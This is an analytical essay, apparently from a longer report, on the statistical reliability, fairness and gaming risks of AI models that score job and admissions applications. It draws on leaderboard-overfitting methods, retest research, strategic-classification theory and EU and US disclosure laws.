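The required size of the holdout set grows only logarithmically with the number of questions. It grows roughly with the square root of the budget, so doubling the set allows about four times as many overfitted models. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as a limit of the method, because a developer who keeps submitting overfitted models will exhaust the budget.

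### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler method for competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit predictions again and again and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder announces a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin:

1. Score the submission against the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the best announced score by more than the margin, announce the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
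3. Otherwise, announce the previous best again.

With a margin of one percentage point, a team might see the following:

| Submission | Actual score | Announced score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 70% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71% |

The team can't tell that its second submission beat its third, so it can't build on differences that may be due to chance.

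Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that exploits such differences when a leaderboard reports every score. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. Each kept list beat chance slightly by luck, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, 400 random lists are enough to reach about 57% on the leaderboard, although the combined list would still score 50% on new questions.

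With k submissions and n hidden answers, the error under plain reporting can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 hidden answers, increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 but the second by only 1.1. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log(k) / n).

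A simulation of the attack on 4,000 hidden answers used a version of the Ladder that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between two submissions. The error was no larger than luck alone would produce for the best of the random lists, which is a little over two percentage points for 400 lists. Every announced improvement raises the score that the next random list has to beat, so few lists succeed.

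The Ladder did little harm to honest teams in a test on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. It produced almost the same rankings as plain reporting, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. However, teams had overfitted very little in that competition, so it was not a demanding test of how well the Ladder protects against overfitting.

The guarantee weakens if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A coaching firm with 100 clients is in much the same position as a participant with 100 accounts.

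### Why the Ladder does not stop gaming

Thresholdout and the Ladder stop people from exploiting chance patterns in a finite sample, which shrink as the sample grows and change when a new one is drawn. But if a language model gives an extra half-point for a confident tone, it will do so in every future batch of applications. An applicant who adopts the tone could raise their score by more than the Ladder's margin, and the announced score would correctly predict what the same scorer will give next time. The margin hides only small effects from an individual applicant.

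The Ladder is more useful against random variation in scores. Hatzel and colleagues rescored papers without editing them, and more than half ended with a different score. If applicants can revise and resubmit, a margin larger than this variation gives them less reason to resubmit the same text in the hope of a lucky score.

If an organisation's own staff keep adjusting a prompt until the AI scores match the same 200 human-rated applications, they will overestimate the scorer's validity, which is the mistake these methods were designed to prevent. They can avoid this by keeping a second set of human ratings and either using it once, for a final check, or consulting it only through a method such as Thresholdout.

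### Retake rules and retest gains

Limits on repeat attempts are older than adaptive testing. Stocking notes that paper testing programmes controlled exposure by regulating how often they reused a test form and how often a candidate could retake the test. Computerised programmes still have retake rules. In the mid-2020s, for example, the GRE allowed one attempt every 21 days and up to five in any twelve months.

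People who retake a test usually do better. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, cite estimates that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants to employers and educational programmes retake tests of cognitive ability. Their meta-analysis found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average person above 60% of test takers. The gain was larger when people had coaching or retook an identical test.

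Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who took tests of cognitive ability and oral communication. Scores rose significantly from the first attempt to the second and again from the second to the third. The tests were identical each time, so some of the gain may have come from remembering the questions.

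Personality questionnaires are a closer parallel to AI scorers, because applicants must guess which answers the employer wants. *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects* reports that on several scales, applicants with low first scores gained more than one standard deviation when they tried again. Luck probably explains only part of this. If a scale has a reliability of 0.8, someone who first scored two standard deviations below average should gain about 0.4 standard deviations on a second attempt without changing anything. Personality rarely changes much between two job applications, so much of the rest probably came from applicants describing themselves differently. An applicant rejected by an AI scorer can likewise change how they present themselves without becoming more qualified.

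### How retries reward luck

If only a person's best score counts, every extra attempt is another chance to be lucky. When the luck in each attempt is independent and follows a normal curve, the best of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the person's true level. These are standard deviations of luck, which is only part of the variation in scores. If all test takers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, the luck in them has a standard deviation of √(1 − reliability). The expected gains are then:

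| Attempts | In standard deviations of luck | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Retries matter most near a pass mark. Suppose a test's reliability is 0.8 and a person's true level is half a standard deviation below the pass mark. They have a 13% chance of passing on one attempt and a 51% chance of passing at least once in five. But retries also help people who failed through bad luck. Someone whose true level is half a standard deviation above the mark has a 13% chance of failing one attempt, but less than a 2% chance of failing two in a row.

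Unequal numbers of attempts make comparisons unfair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, where a few preferred companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation of equally good versions with an average score of 1,200, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. Companies without this access could therefore rank lower with equally good models.

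### Averaging, waiting periods and other remedies

Averaging all of a person's attempts removes much of the reward for luck. Suppose people try a second time only if their first score was below their true level. Final scores are then too high by an average of 0.48 standard deviations of luck if the best score counts, 0.40 if the latest counts and 0.20 if the programme averages them. Using the latest score helps little because people who were lucky the first time don't try again. If there is a pass mark, using the latest score instead of the best makes no difference, since everyone stops after passing.

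Averaging puts applicants who have improved at a disadvantage. An applicant who spends a year learning a skill gets credit for only half the improvement if the programme averages the scores from before and after. The programme can reduce this problem by ignoring scores older than a year or so.

A waiting period gives people time to improve and limits how many attempts they can make in a year, but it does not reduce the luck in each attempt. If the organisation also rotates its AI scorers, a different one may score a returning applicant. Waiting periods are hardest on people who need a result soon, such as those who are out of work. They also do little against a coaching firm, which has new clients in every round.

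With AI scoring, an organisation can reduce the effect of luck without restricting retries by scoring the same submission several times and averaging the results. If someone resubmits an application with no relevant changes, it can return the earlier score. It can also give everyone free practice before the first attempt, so that people who can't afford coaching or repeated applications are less disadvantaged by unfamiliarity with the process.

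### When hiding the rule backfires

Limits on feedback rest on the idea that people who know less about a rule will game it less. Strategic classification is the mathematical study of decision rules when people can change what the decision-maker sees. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses it to show that hiding a rule can lead to more mistakes.

Suppose that loan applicants with a credit score of at least 50 will repay, and that anyone can add up to 10 points with tricks such as holding extra credit cards. A bank that expects this sets the cutoff at 60. If the cutoff is public, everyone from 50 to 59 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan. Nobody below 50 can reach 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

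If the bank hides its bar of 60 and applicants think it is 57, those from 50 to 56 raise their scores to 57 and the bank rejects them. Those from 57 to 59 do nothing because they think they are already safe, and the bank rejects them too. An error of only three points has lost every qualified applicant below 60 a loan.

Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity". They measured it with 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper, simulating how applicants would change six details such as the amount requested. When applicants learned the rule from only a few earlier decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points, and roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have got a loan under a public rule were rejected. When applicants learned from 4,096 decisions, secrecy still raised the error rate by about four points.

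Secrecy especially harmed people with few or unrepresentative contacts. In one simulated case, a woman would have got the loan with her true details. All but one of the contacts she learned from had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused.

These results depend on a bank that raises its cutoff because it expects everyone to game the rule correctly. In other settings the price of opacity can be negative, which means that secrecy sometimes reduces errors. The bank could also adjust exactly for gaming, because nobody could add more than 10 points. An organisation can't easily do the same with a language model, since the gain from rewriting varies between applicants. It also can't publish the whole scoring rule, because much of it comes from the model's training. The research therefore gives clearer support for publishing criteria than for publishing everything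 that affects a score.

Changing a hidden rule can confuse applicants further. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ determines how much weight older rules keep. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times as many mistakes. An organisation that rotates secret scorers may similarly reject good applicants who followed advice about the previous scorer.

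### Unequal inside knowledge

Secrecy also makes private knowledge more valuable. An applicant who has friends at the organisation or can pay a coaching firm learns more about a hidden rule than someone applying alone. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) reviews research in which people see scored examples only from others like themselves, which leads to unfair differences between groups. Cohen and colleagues prove that unequal access to language models leads to unequal hiring outcomes even if no applicant knows the scoring rule.

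Partial disclosure of a scoring rule may be fairer than either full secrecy or full publication. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) compares groups that find it harder or easier to change their applications. If people take unreliable information about the rule at face value, the gap in outcomes between the groups can grow without limit as the information gets worse. If they weigh it against what they already believed, the gap stays bounded and is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

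Honest applicants also lose useful feedback. Someone who gets only a rejection may spend months rewriting a cover letter when the problem was a missing certificate.

### Random rules

An organisation could publish its rule and still discourage gaming by making the outcome partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that this can work better than any fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 50, one extra point takes an applicant at 49 from certain rejection to certain acceptance. If the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily from 0% at 40 to 100% at 60, each extra point adds only five percentage points. Nobody then has a reason to gain points dishonestly if doing so is worthwhile only when each point adds more than 10 percentage points.

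This leads the organisation to make some wrong decisions, because an unqualified person with a score of 45 now gets in 25% of the time. The arrangement is also unstable, because once everyone submits an honest score, the organisation would make fewer mistakes by going back to the fixed cutoff, and applicants who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg add that the law may require identical outcomes for identical applicants.

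They therefore suggest a fixed rule that uses less precise information about each person. In some of their examples, this improves both accuracy and fairness between groups. An organisation can also commit more easily to not collecting information than to ignoring what it already has. All their results concern a single score.

A random rule is much less attractive when applicants can easily rewrite their applications. To deter gaming, the chance of acceptance must rise so slowly with the score that rewriting isn't worth the effort and expense, which Cohen and colleagues treat as negligible when applicants use a language model. The chance of acceptance would then have to be almost the same at every score, which makes selection close to a lottery.

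### Legal duties to explain decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a phone company, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month.

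The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data the firm used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

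An organisation can explain an AI scorer's result by changing one fact in the application, scoring both versions several times and comparing the averages. It might find that a missing certificate lowered the score, which is useful for an honest applicant to know. Coaching firms can collect these explanations too, but explanations about qualifications that applicants must prove give them little help in gaming the scorer.

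Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) lists employment and education among the areas the high-risk rules cover. According to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system owes the explanation, even if a person took part in the decision.

It is unclear whether this right already has any effect in late 2026. Amendments in force since 27 July postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, which suggests that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules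 apply.

Colorado is one of two American states that will introduce new duties on 1 January 2027. Its law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas including employment and education. Organisations must tell people about the tool before using it (DLA Piper, 2026). After an adverse outcome, they must explain the tool's role and offer a meaningful human review. The state's attorney general must adopt detailed disclosure rules by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

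Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025) reports that California's duties begin on the same day for businesses that use automated tools to make significant decisions. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the duties don't apply if a person understands the tool's output, weighs it with other information, and has the authority to change the decision.

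Testing programmes faced a stricter duty decades earlier, when New York's test disclosure law of 1979 required the makers of admissions tests to release the questions and correct answers after reporting the scores, and to let test takers see their own answers on request. This let people check the marking, but it made the released questions useless for later tests, which is a serious problem for an adaptive programme.

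Similarly, an organisation that asks applicants secret follow-up questions can release the questions and their rubrics, with marked examples, after each round, provided it writes new ones for the next.

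## What exposure limits cost in measurement precision

Adaptive tests are short because they give each person the most informative items. An exposure limit withholds some of those items from some people, which makes the score less precise or the test longer. By contrast, an organisation that draws at random from equally good AI scorers does not give any applicant a worse measurement.

### Precision and test length under a cap

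For a person whose ability matches the items' difficulty, ten items with a discrimination of 2 give total information of 10 and a standard error of 0.32. If exposure control replaces them with ten items with a discrimination of 1, the standard error doubles to 0.63, and the test needs forty such items to get back to 0.32. Exposure control therefore increases the error of a fixed-length test and adds questions to a test that stops once the estimate is precise enough.

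Most pools contain items of every quality in between, so the loss is usually smaller. Suppose the discriminations in a pool range evenly from 0.5 to 2.0, each test has 20 items, and every item has the right difficulty for the person. With a cap of 0.20, the programme must keep at least 100 items in use, and it does best to use the sharpest 100 equally. The standard errors, with reliability in brackets for abilities that have a standard deviation of 1, are:

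| Cap | Items in use | Pool of 400 | Pool of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.228 (0.95) | 0.226 (0.95) |
| 0.20 | 100 | 0.246 (0.94) | 0.235 (0.95) |
| 0.10 | 200 | 0.273 (0.93) | 0.246 (0.94) |
| 0.05 | 400 | 0.338 (0.90) | 0.273 (0.93) |

A mild exposure cap reduces precision only a little because the hundredth-best item is nearly as informative as the best. Precision falls steeply once the programme has to use the bottom half of its pool. Someone whose ability is 0.3 above a pass mark fails 9% of the time with no cap, 11% with a cap of 0.20, and 19% with a cap of 0.05 and the smaller pool.

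In this example, doubling the pool makes up for halving the cap. Chang's simulations showed that adding items without lowering the cap does little for security. It can still improve precision, because the programme has a better selection of items to choose from.

A longer test can't always recover the precision lost to an exposure cap. The average information per test can't exceed the cap multiplied by the total information in the pool. The 400 items in this pool have a total information of 175, so a cap of 0.10 limits the average to 17.5 even with 40 items per test, while the uncapped test reaches 19.3 with 20 items. With a cap of 0.20, the limit is 35, and 25 items are enough to match the uncapped test.

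Published simulations also suggest that moderate exposure control reduces precision only slightly. According to Georgiadou and colleagues, Revuelta and Ponsoda found that both the restricted and the progressive method maintained good precision. Parshall and colleagues reported that freezing overused items in a stratified test kept exposure at its target without an unacceptable loss of precision. The acceptable loss depends on the decision, and is smaller for a licensing exam with many candidates near the pass mark than for a practice test.

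In *Balancing Test Accuracy and Security in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Feng, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off using more than four million answers that real people gave to about 1,700 questions from a Massachusetts test of adult reading and mathematics. Their program learns from past answers which question to ask next, and one setting controls how strongly it favours variety. When the setting is zero, the program chooses questions for accuracy alone, and at very high values it chooses them at random.

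Accuracy here means how well the program predicted each person's answers to other questions. Raising the program's variety setting reduced exposure, overlap and accuracy. At the same level of exposure or overlap, however, the program was more accurate than a conventional selection rule. A better selection rule may therefore offset some of the accuracy lost by limiting exposure. The program could choose only among questions that each person had already answered, so the results partly reflect which questions were selected in the original test.

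### Who bears the loss

An average standard error can hide large losses among very able and very weak test takers, because most pools have few items at their level. Suppose a pool has 400 items with a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties that follow a normal curve around the average. A 20-item test with no cap uses the 20 items closest to the person's ability. If a cap of 0.20 applies separately at each ability level, the test has to draw from the closest 100:

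| Ability | Share of people above it | Standard error, no cap | Standard error, cap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.32 | 0.43 |

For a person of average ability, the closest 100 items all lie within about a third of a unit. For someone at 2.5, the closest 100 include items with difficulties as low as about 0.7, and that person will almost certainly get the easiest of them right. Few people are at this level, so the average error in a simulation would hardly change, but they may be the people a scholarship committee most needs to tell apart.

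A single cap on overall exposure avoids most of this loss, since few people outside the top group need the hardest items, but it doesn't limit how often people within that group see them. To get both security and precision at the top, a programme has to write more hard items.

### When a stricter cap is worth it

Standard errors from simulations usually assume that no test taker knows any items in advance. If a test taker does, the error in their score also includes bias from the leak. In the example with 400 items and discriminations from 0.5 to 2.0, one friend who remembers a whole test would reveal, on average, a tenth of the test taker's items with an exposure cap of 0.10 and a twentieth with a cap of 0.05.

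The formula for leaked items gives an approximate bias, once divided by the average discrimination of the items in use. It can then be combined with the standard error by adding the squares and taking the square root:

| Cap | Bias, one informant | Total error, one informant | Bias, five informants | Total error, five informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

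With one informant, the stricter cap makes even the cheat's score less accurate, because the random error it adds outweighs the bias it removes. With five informants, it nearly halves the total error in the cheat's score. In both cases, the stricter cap makes honest test takers' scores less precise, with no reduction in bias to offset the loss, so the best cap depends on how many people cheat and how well organised they are.

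### Repeatable scores and accurate scores

AI scorers differ from test items in that an organisation can choose several of about the same quality. To see what a random draw among them costs, it helps to split the variation in scores into components. Suppose each score is the sum of three parts:

- The quality of the submission, which has a variance of 1.0 across applicants.
- A scorer-specific error with a variance of 0.5. This is one scorer's lasting misjudgement of a particular submission, for example because it likes the applicant's confident tone.
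- A run-to-run error with a variance of 0.3, which changes each time the scorer reads the same text.

We assume for now that the scorers are equally severe and that their errors are independent. A single score then has a total variance of 1.8. If the organisation runs one fixed scorer twice, both scores contain the same quality component and the same scorer-specific error. The repeat reliability is therefore high, at 1.5 / 1.8, or 0.83, but only 1 / 1.8, or 0.56, of the variance reflects quality.

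If the organisation draws a new scorer at random each time, only quality recurs, and both figures are 0.56. With a panel of four scorers, averaging divides the error variance of 0.8 by four, so both figures are 1 / 1.2, or 0.83:

| Arrangement | Runs per submission | Repeat reliability | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed scorer | 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| One fixed scorer, average of four runs | 4 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
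| One scorer drawn at random | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Average of four different scorers | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

When an organisation switches from a fixed scorer to a random draw, its repeat reliability will fall from 0.83 to 0.56, but its scores will be exactly as accurate as before. The fixed scorer made the same mistakes both times, and a check that only repeats the scoring can't detect them. So the organisation may wrongly conclude that its scoring has got worse.

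The figures for random draws and panels assume that the repeat scoring uses different scorers. With a pool of five, a random draw would pick the same scorer again one time in five, and the measured reliability would be 0.61. If the same panel of four repeated the scoring, the reliability would be 0.94, well above the share that reflects quality.

Running a fixed scorer four times makes its scores highly repeatable but only slightly more accurate, because averaging reduces run-to-run error but not the error specific to that scorer. A panel of four different scorers is much more accurate for the same amount of computation. If the organisation accepts the 10% of applicants with the highest scores, their average quality is 1.31 standard deviations above the mean with a single scorer and 1.60 with the panel.

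Exposure control therefore reduces a test's precision, but using a pool of equally good AI scorers does not. The organisation can even gain precision by paying for more than one scorer per submission.

### How much AI scores vary

Hatzel and colleagues measured stability separately from their editing experiment. They had four downloadable models review each of the 984 papers three times with each of five prompts. In 40.5% of cases, the three runs did not all give the same score. In 22.1%, the highest and lowest scores differed by more than half a point on a 1-to-5 scale.

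The share of papers with differing scores ranged from 8.8% to 84.7%, depending on the model and prompt. Part of this variation comes from the scoring scale. One prompt required whole-number scores, so every disagreement was at least a full point. Qwen3.6-35B gave differing scores for 79% of papers under a prompt that allowed half points, but only 61% under the whole-number prompt, because rounding hides some small differences. Rounding also enlarges the differences that remain, so the share of papers whose scores differed by more than half a point rose from 20% to 61%.

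Llama-3.3-70B was the most repeatable of the six models in the study, but Qwen was the most accurate. Whichever prompt was used, Llama gave differing scores for at most 27% of papers and Qwen for at least 51%. Averaged over prompts, Qwen's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the closest human score, compared with 0.18 for Llama's.

Changing the prompt shifted results more than repeating a run, and no prompt was best for every model. The average gap between a model's scores and human scores varied by about 0.02 points between runs and by up to about 0.25 between prompts. An organisation that tests one prompt repeatedly will therefore miss a large source of variation.

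Résumé scorers show similar problems. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, published the code of an AI résumé scorer. The engineer Dan Kinsky ran it on one résumé 100 times and got scores from 66 to 99 (Kinsky (2026), in *HackerRank open sourced its ATS*). With a cutoff of 85, the same résumé would have failed 65% of the time. Kinsky used the default model, Gemma 3 4B, with its randomness setting close to zero. The model is small enough to run on a personal computer.

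The variation came mainly from categories that need judgement. Technical skills, which the model could treat as a checklist, received 8 out of 10 in 98 runs, while scores for personal projects varied widely. With a Gemini model, the total varied less, from 48 to 64 over 50 runs, and work experience received the full 25 points every time. An old résumé with a single internship also received 25. If a category gives everyone the same score, its scores are repeatable, but an employer can't use them to distinguish between applicants.

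Reliability depends on how much applicants differ relative to random error, and a single résumé can't show how much they differ. Taylor Sullivan, an executive at the assessment company Workera, argues in *The HackerRank Open-Source ATS Didn't Have a Bug* that the scorer had no reliability on this résumé, which is true only in a trivial sense. If other résumés' average scores ranged from 20 to 95, the ranking would still be fairly reliable with a random error of several points.

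Sullivan recommends averaging several scores, which makes decisions more consistent but not more favourable. Based on Kinsky's figures, the résumé probably averaged about 82.5, with a standard deviation of six or seven points for single scores. If the scores followed a normal curve, averaging four would raise the chance of failing at a cutoff of 85 from 65% to nearly 80%, and averaging sixteen would raise it to about 94%. This is because the applicant's usual score is below the cutoff, and averaging more scores makes passing by luck less likely.

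Commercial products can score identical applications differently too. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, by sending identical CVs to ten identical job listings. In its report, *Humanless Resources?*, Talenteria's scores for one legal officer's CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and two of the ten were below the cutoff of 6 that the group later set. Talenteria's AI interviewer scored the same scripted answers from 4.9 to 6.0. The company replied that it had since changed its model and scoring, so the current product may behave differently.

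### When a pool of scorers loses precision

Drawing scorers at random reduces precision if some scorers are less precise than others. Suppose half the pool has a total error variance of 0.8, as above, and the other half has 2.0. The average is 1.4, so the share of score variance that reflects quality falls from 0.56 to 0.42. For applicants who get a weaker scorer, the error variance is the full 2.0.

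Weak scorers do less harm in a panel, where scores are averaged. If the scorers' errors are independent, averaging one scorer with an error variance of 0.8 and another with 2.0 gives an error variance of (0.8 + 2.0) / 4, or 0.7, slightly lower than the better scorer's 0.8. Adding the weaker scorer helps as long as its error variance is less than three times that of the better one. Giving the better scorer more weight improves the result further.

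An organisation needs human ratings to find out which scorers are weaker, and these ratings are noisy themselves. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.26 with individual human scores and Claude's at 0.12, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14 with each other. GPT-5.1 may be the better scorer, but with human ratings this noisy, 60 papers are too few to settle the question.

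Their larger comparison used reviews from the actual conference, some of which a detection program had identified as AI-written. They calculated how often an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one. The figure was 82% for human reviews and 71% for AI-written reviews, but much of this gap could come from averaging more human reviews per paper. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%, and combining all the reviews gave 88%. Because the conference's decision-makers had read these reviews, the figures measure how well scores predicted decisions, not how well they measured quality.

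Errors that all scorers share also limit how accurately a pool can measure quality. The effective number of scorers measures this limit. If half of the scorer-specific variance in the earlier example is common to every scorer, a panel of four has a total variance of 1.39, and the share of its variance that reflects quality falls from 0.83 to 0.72. The agreement between two such panels still rises to 0.90, because they make the same mistakes.

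### Putting scorers on one scale

Unequal severity causes error when different applicants get different scorers. If the same scorer or panel marks everyone, it is harmless, since adding a point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Baumann and colleagues found average scores of 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude. With those averages, an average paper would pass a cutoff of 7 if a conference drew GPT as its scorer and fail if it drew Claude.

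Drawing between two scorers whose averages are 1.2 points apart adds 0.6², or 0.36, to the error variance. If one point equals one standard deviation of quality, the share of score variance that reflects quality falls from 0.56 to 0.46 in the earlier example. Linking removes this loss by putting the scorers on a common scale:

1. Choose a set of submissions that resembles the ones the organisation expects to receive.
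2. Have every scorer mark the whole set.
3. Calculate each scorer's mean and standard deviation on the set.
4. Convert later scores from scorer A to scorer B's scale with the formula below.

linked score = mean of B + (SD of B / SD of A) × (score from A − mean of A)

Suppose GPT's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and Claude's have one of 1.2. A GPT score of 8.1 is one standard deviation above GPT's average, so it corresponds to a score one standard deviation above Claude's average of 6.1, which is 7.3. Subtracting only the difference in averages would give 6.9 and disadvantage strong papers that GPT read.

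Using the same submissions for every scorer makes linking more precise because differences in quality cancel out. With the variance components above, the difference between two scorers' marks for the same submission has a variance of 1.6. If each scorer marked different submissions, it would be 3.6. With a common set of 100 submissions, the standard error of the estimated difference in severity is 0.13. Separate sets would need 225 submissions each to reach the same precision.

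The common set has to come from the kind of submission the organisation receives, because a model's severity depends on the task. The newsletter SCALIS CareerHack reports a test at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur in which a single product manager's résumé averaged 69.4 with Claude, 50.5 with GPT and 72.8 with Gemini. GPT was much harsher than Claude on this résumé but more generous on Baumann and colleagues' papers. The models and prompts differed between the two settings, so a correction from one could make scores in the other worse.

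Hatzel and colleagues found that the prompt that made Llama's ranking of papers most like human reviewers' yet gave scores that differed from theirs by 1.21 points on average, compared with 1.10 across all prompts. Severity also explains this result, because a prompt can produce a better ranking and still score too high or too low overall. Linking can correct that overall error, so it makes sense to choose a scorer for its ranking and fix its severity afterwards.

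Linking changes the scale of the scores but not what they measure. GPT's and Claude's scores correlate at 0.49, so even after perfect linking, the two models' marks for the same paper would typically differ by about one standard deviation.

### Fairness to applicants with different scorers

A random draw gives every applicant the same chance of getting each scorer, but two identical applications can still get different results. A rejected applicant can reasonably object that another scorer would have said yes. Using one scorer doesn't fully avoid this. Kinsky and Privacy International found that two candidates with the same score on Talenteria could end up in different folders, apparently because of a technical fault. Random assignment makes this luck visible and lets the organisation measure it.

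Consistency can also be unfair when many employers use the same scorer. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) describes a study by Bommasani and colleagues, who found that screening systems from the same few vendors can repeatedly reject the same applicants, with clear racial disparities. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants and always gives the same answer. If ten employers use it, one in five qualified applicants is rejected by all ten. If each employer uses an independent scorer with the same error rate, there are just as many wrong rejections, but almost no qualified applicant is rejected by all ten.

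Equal severity alone doesn't make a draw fair. Take the scorers with error variances of 0.8 and 2.0, and link them so that their scores have the same mean and standard deviation. If the organisation accepts the top 10%, an applicant's chance depends on the draw as follows:

| Applicant's quality | Chance with the more precise scorer | Chance with the less precise scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above average | 62% | 44% |
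| Average | 3% | 6% |

A less precise scorer puts strong applicants at a disadvantage and helps average ones, so the organisation needs scorers that are similar in precision as well as severity. It should also check that the link between scorers holds for different groups of applicants. Two scorers can have the same overall average even if one marks applicants who write in a second language half a point lower. Those applicants' scores would then depend more than others' on which scorer they were assigned.

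Having the same panel score everyone is fairest, but it multiplies the computation. It takes less computation to give each submission a single scorer and send those near the cutoff to three more. If 30% of submissions are close enough, the average is 1.9 runs per submission instead of four. The organisation has to rescore people on both sides of the cutoff. If it rescored only those just below, they would get a second chance, like test takers who are allowed retries, while people who had passed by luck kept their places.

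### Gaming can leave precision figures unchanged

If all scorers give the same applicants a gain, repeating the scoring or adding scorers does not reveal it. Suppose half the applicants, regardless of their quality, use a trick that adds 0.6 to their score from every scorer, and a panel of four scorers accepts the top 10%. About 15% of those who use the trick get in, compared with 5% of the others. The trick also slightly raises the agreement between two panels, from 0.83 to 0.84, because both panels give higher scores to the same people.

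In Privacy International's tests of the Talenteria platform, a technologist's human-written CV received scores between 1.9 and 3.3. A CV that ChatGPT wrote from the job description scored 4.57 nearly every time and never less than 4.4, even though it contained an unfilled placeholder for the applicant's degree. Judged by repeatability alone, the platform did better on the ChatGPT CV. The group tested only one CV of each kind per job, so the size of the ChatGPT CV's advantage may not be typical.

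A scorer can be repeatable and still produce a different shortlist after résumés are rewritten. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) used real résumés and job advertisements from before ChatGPT and ranked applicants by how similar their résumés were to the advertisement, a method that can give the same text the same score every time. After one round of rewriting by language models, more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20 had lost their places. Drawing the new shortlist at random would have displaced three-quarters of them on average.

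Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained something the original résumé did not support. Removing or replacing this material undid nearly all of the apparent improvement in how well the résumés matched the job advertisement, but more than a third of the original top five were still displaced. Checking applicants' claims therefore does not restore the original ranking, though that ranking was not necessarily right, since similarity to an advertisement is only a rough sign of suitability.

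An organisation can add rewritten versions of submissions to the set it uses for linking. If rewriting raises the AI system's scores more than it raises human experts' scores, the organisation can report the difference alongside the standard error. Running the AI system more times will not reduce this difference.
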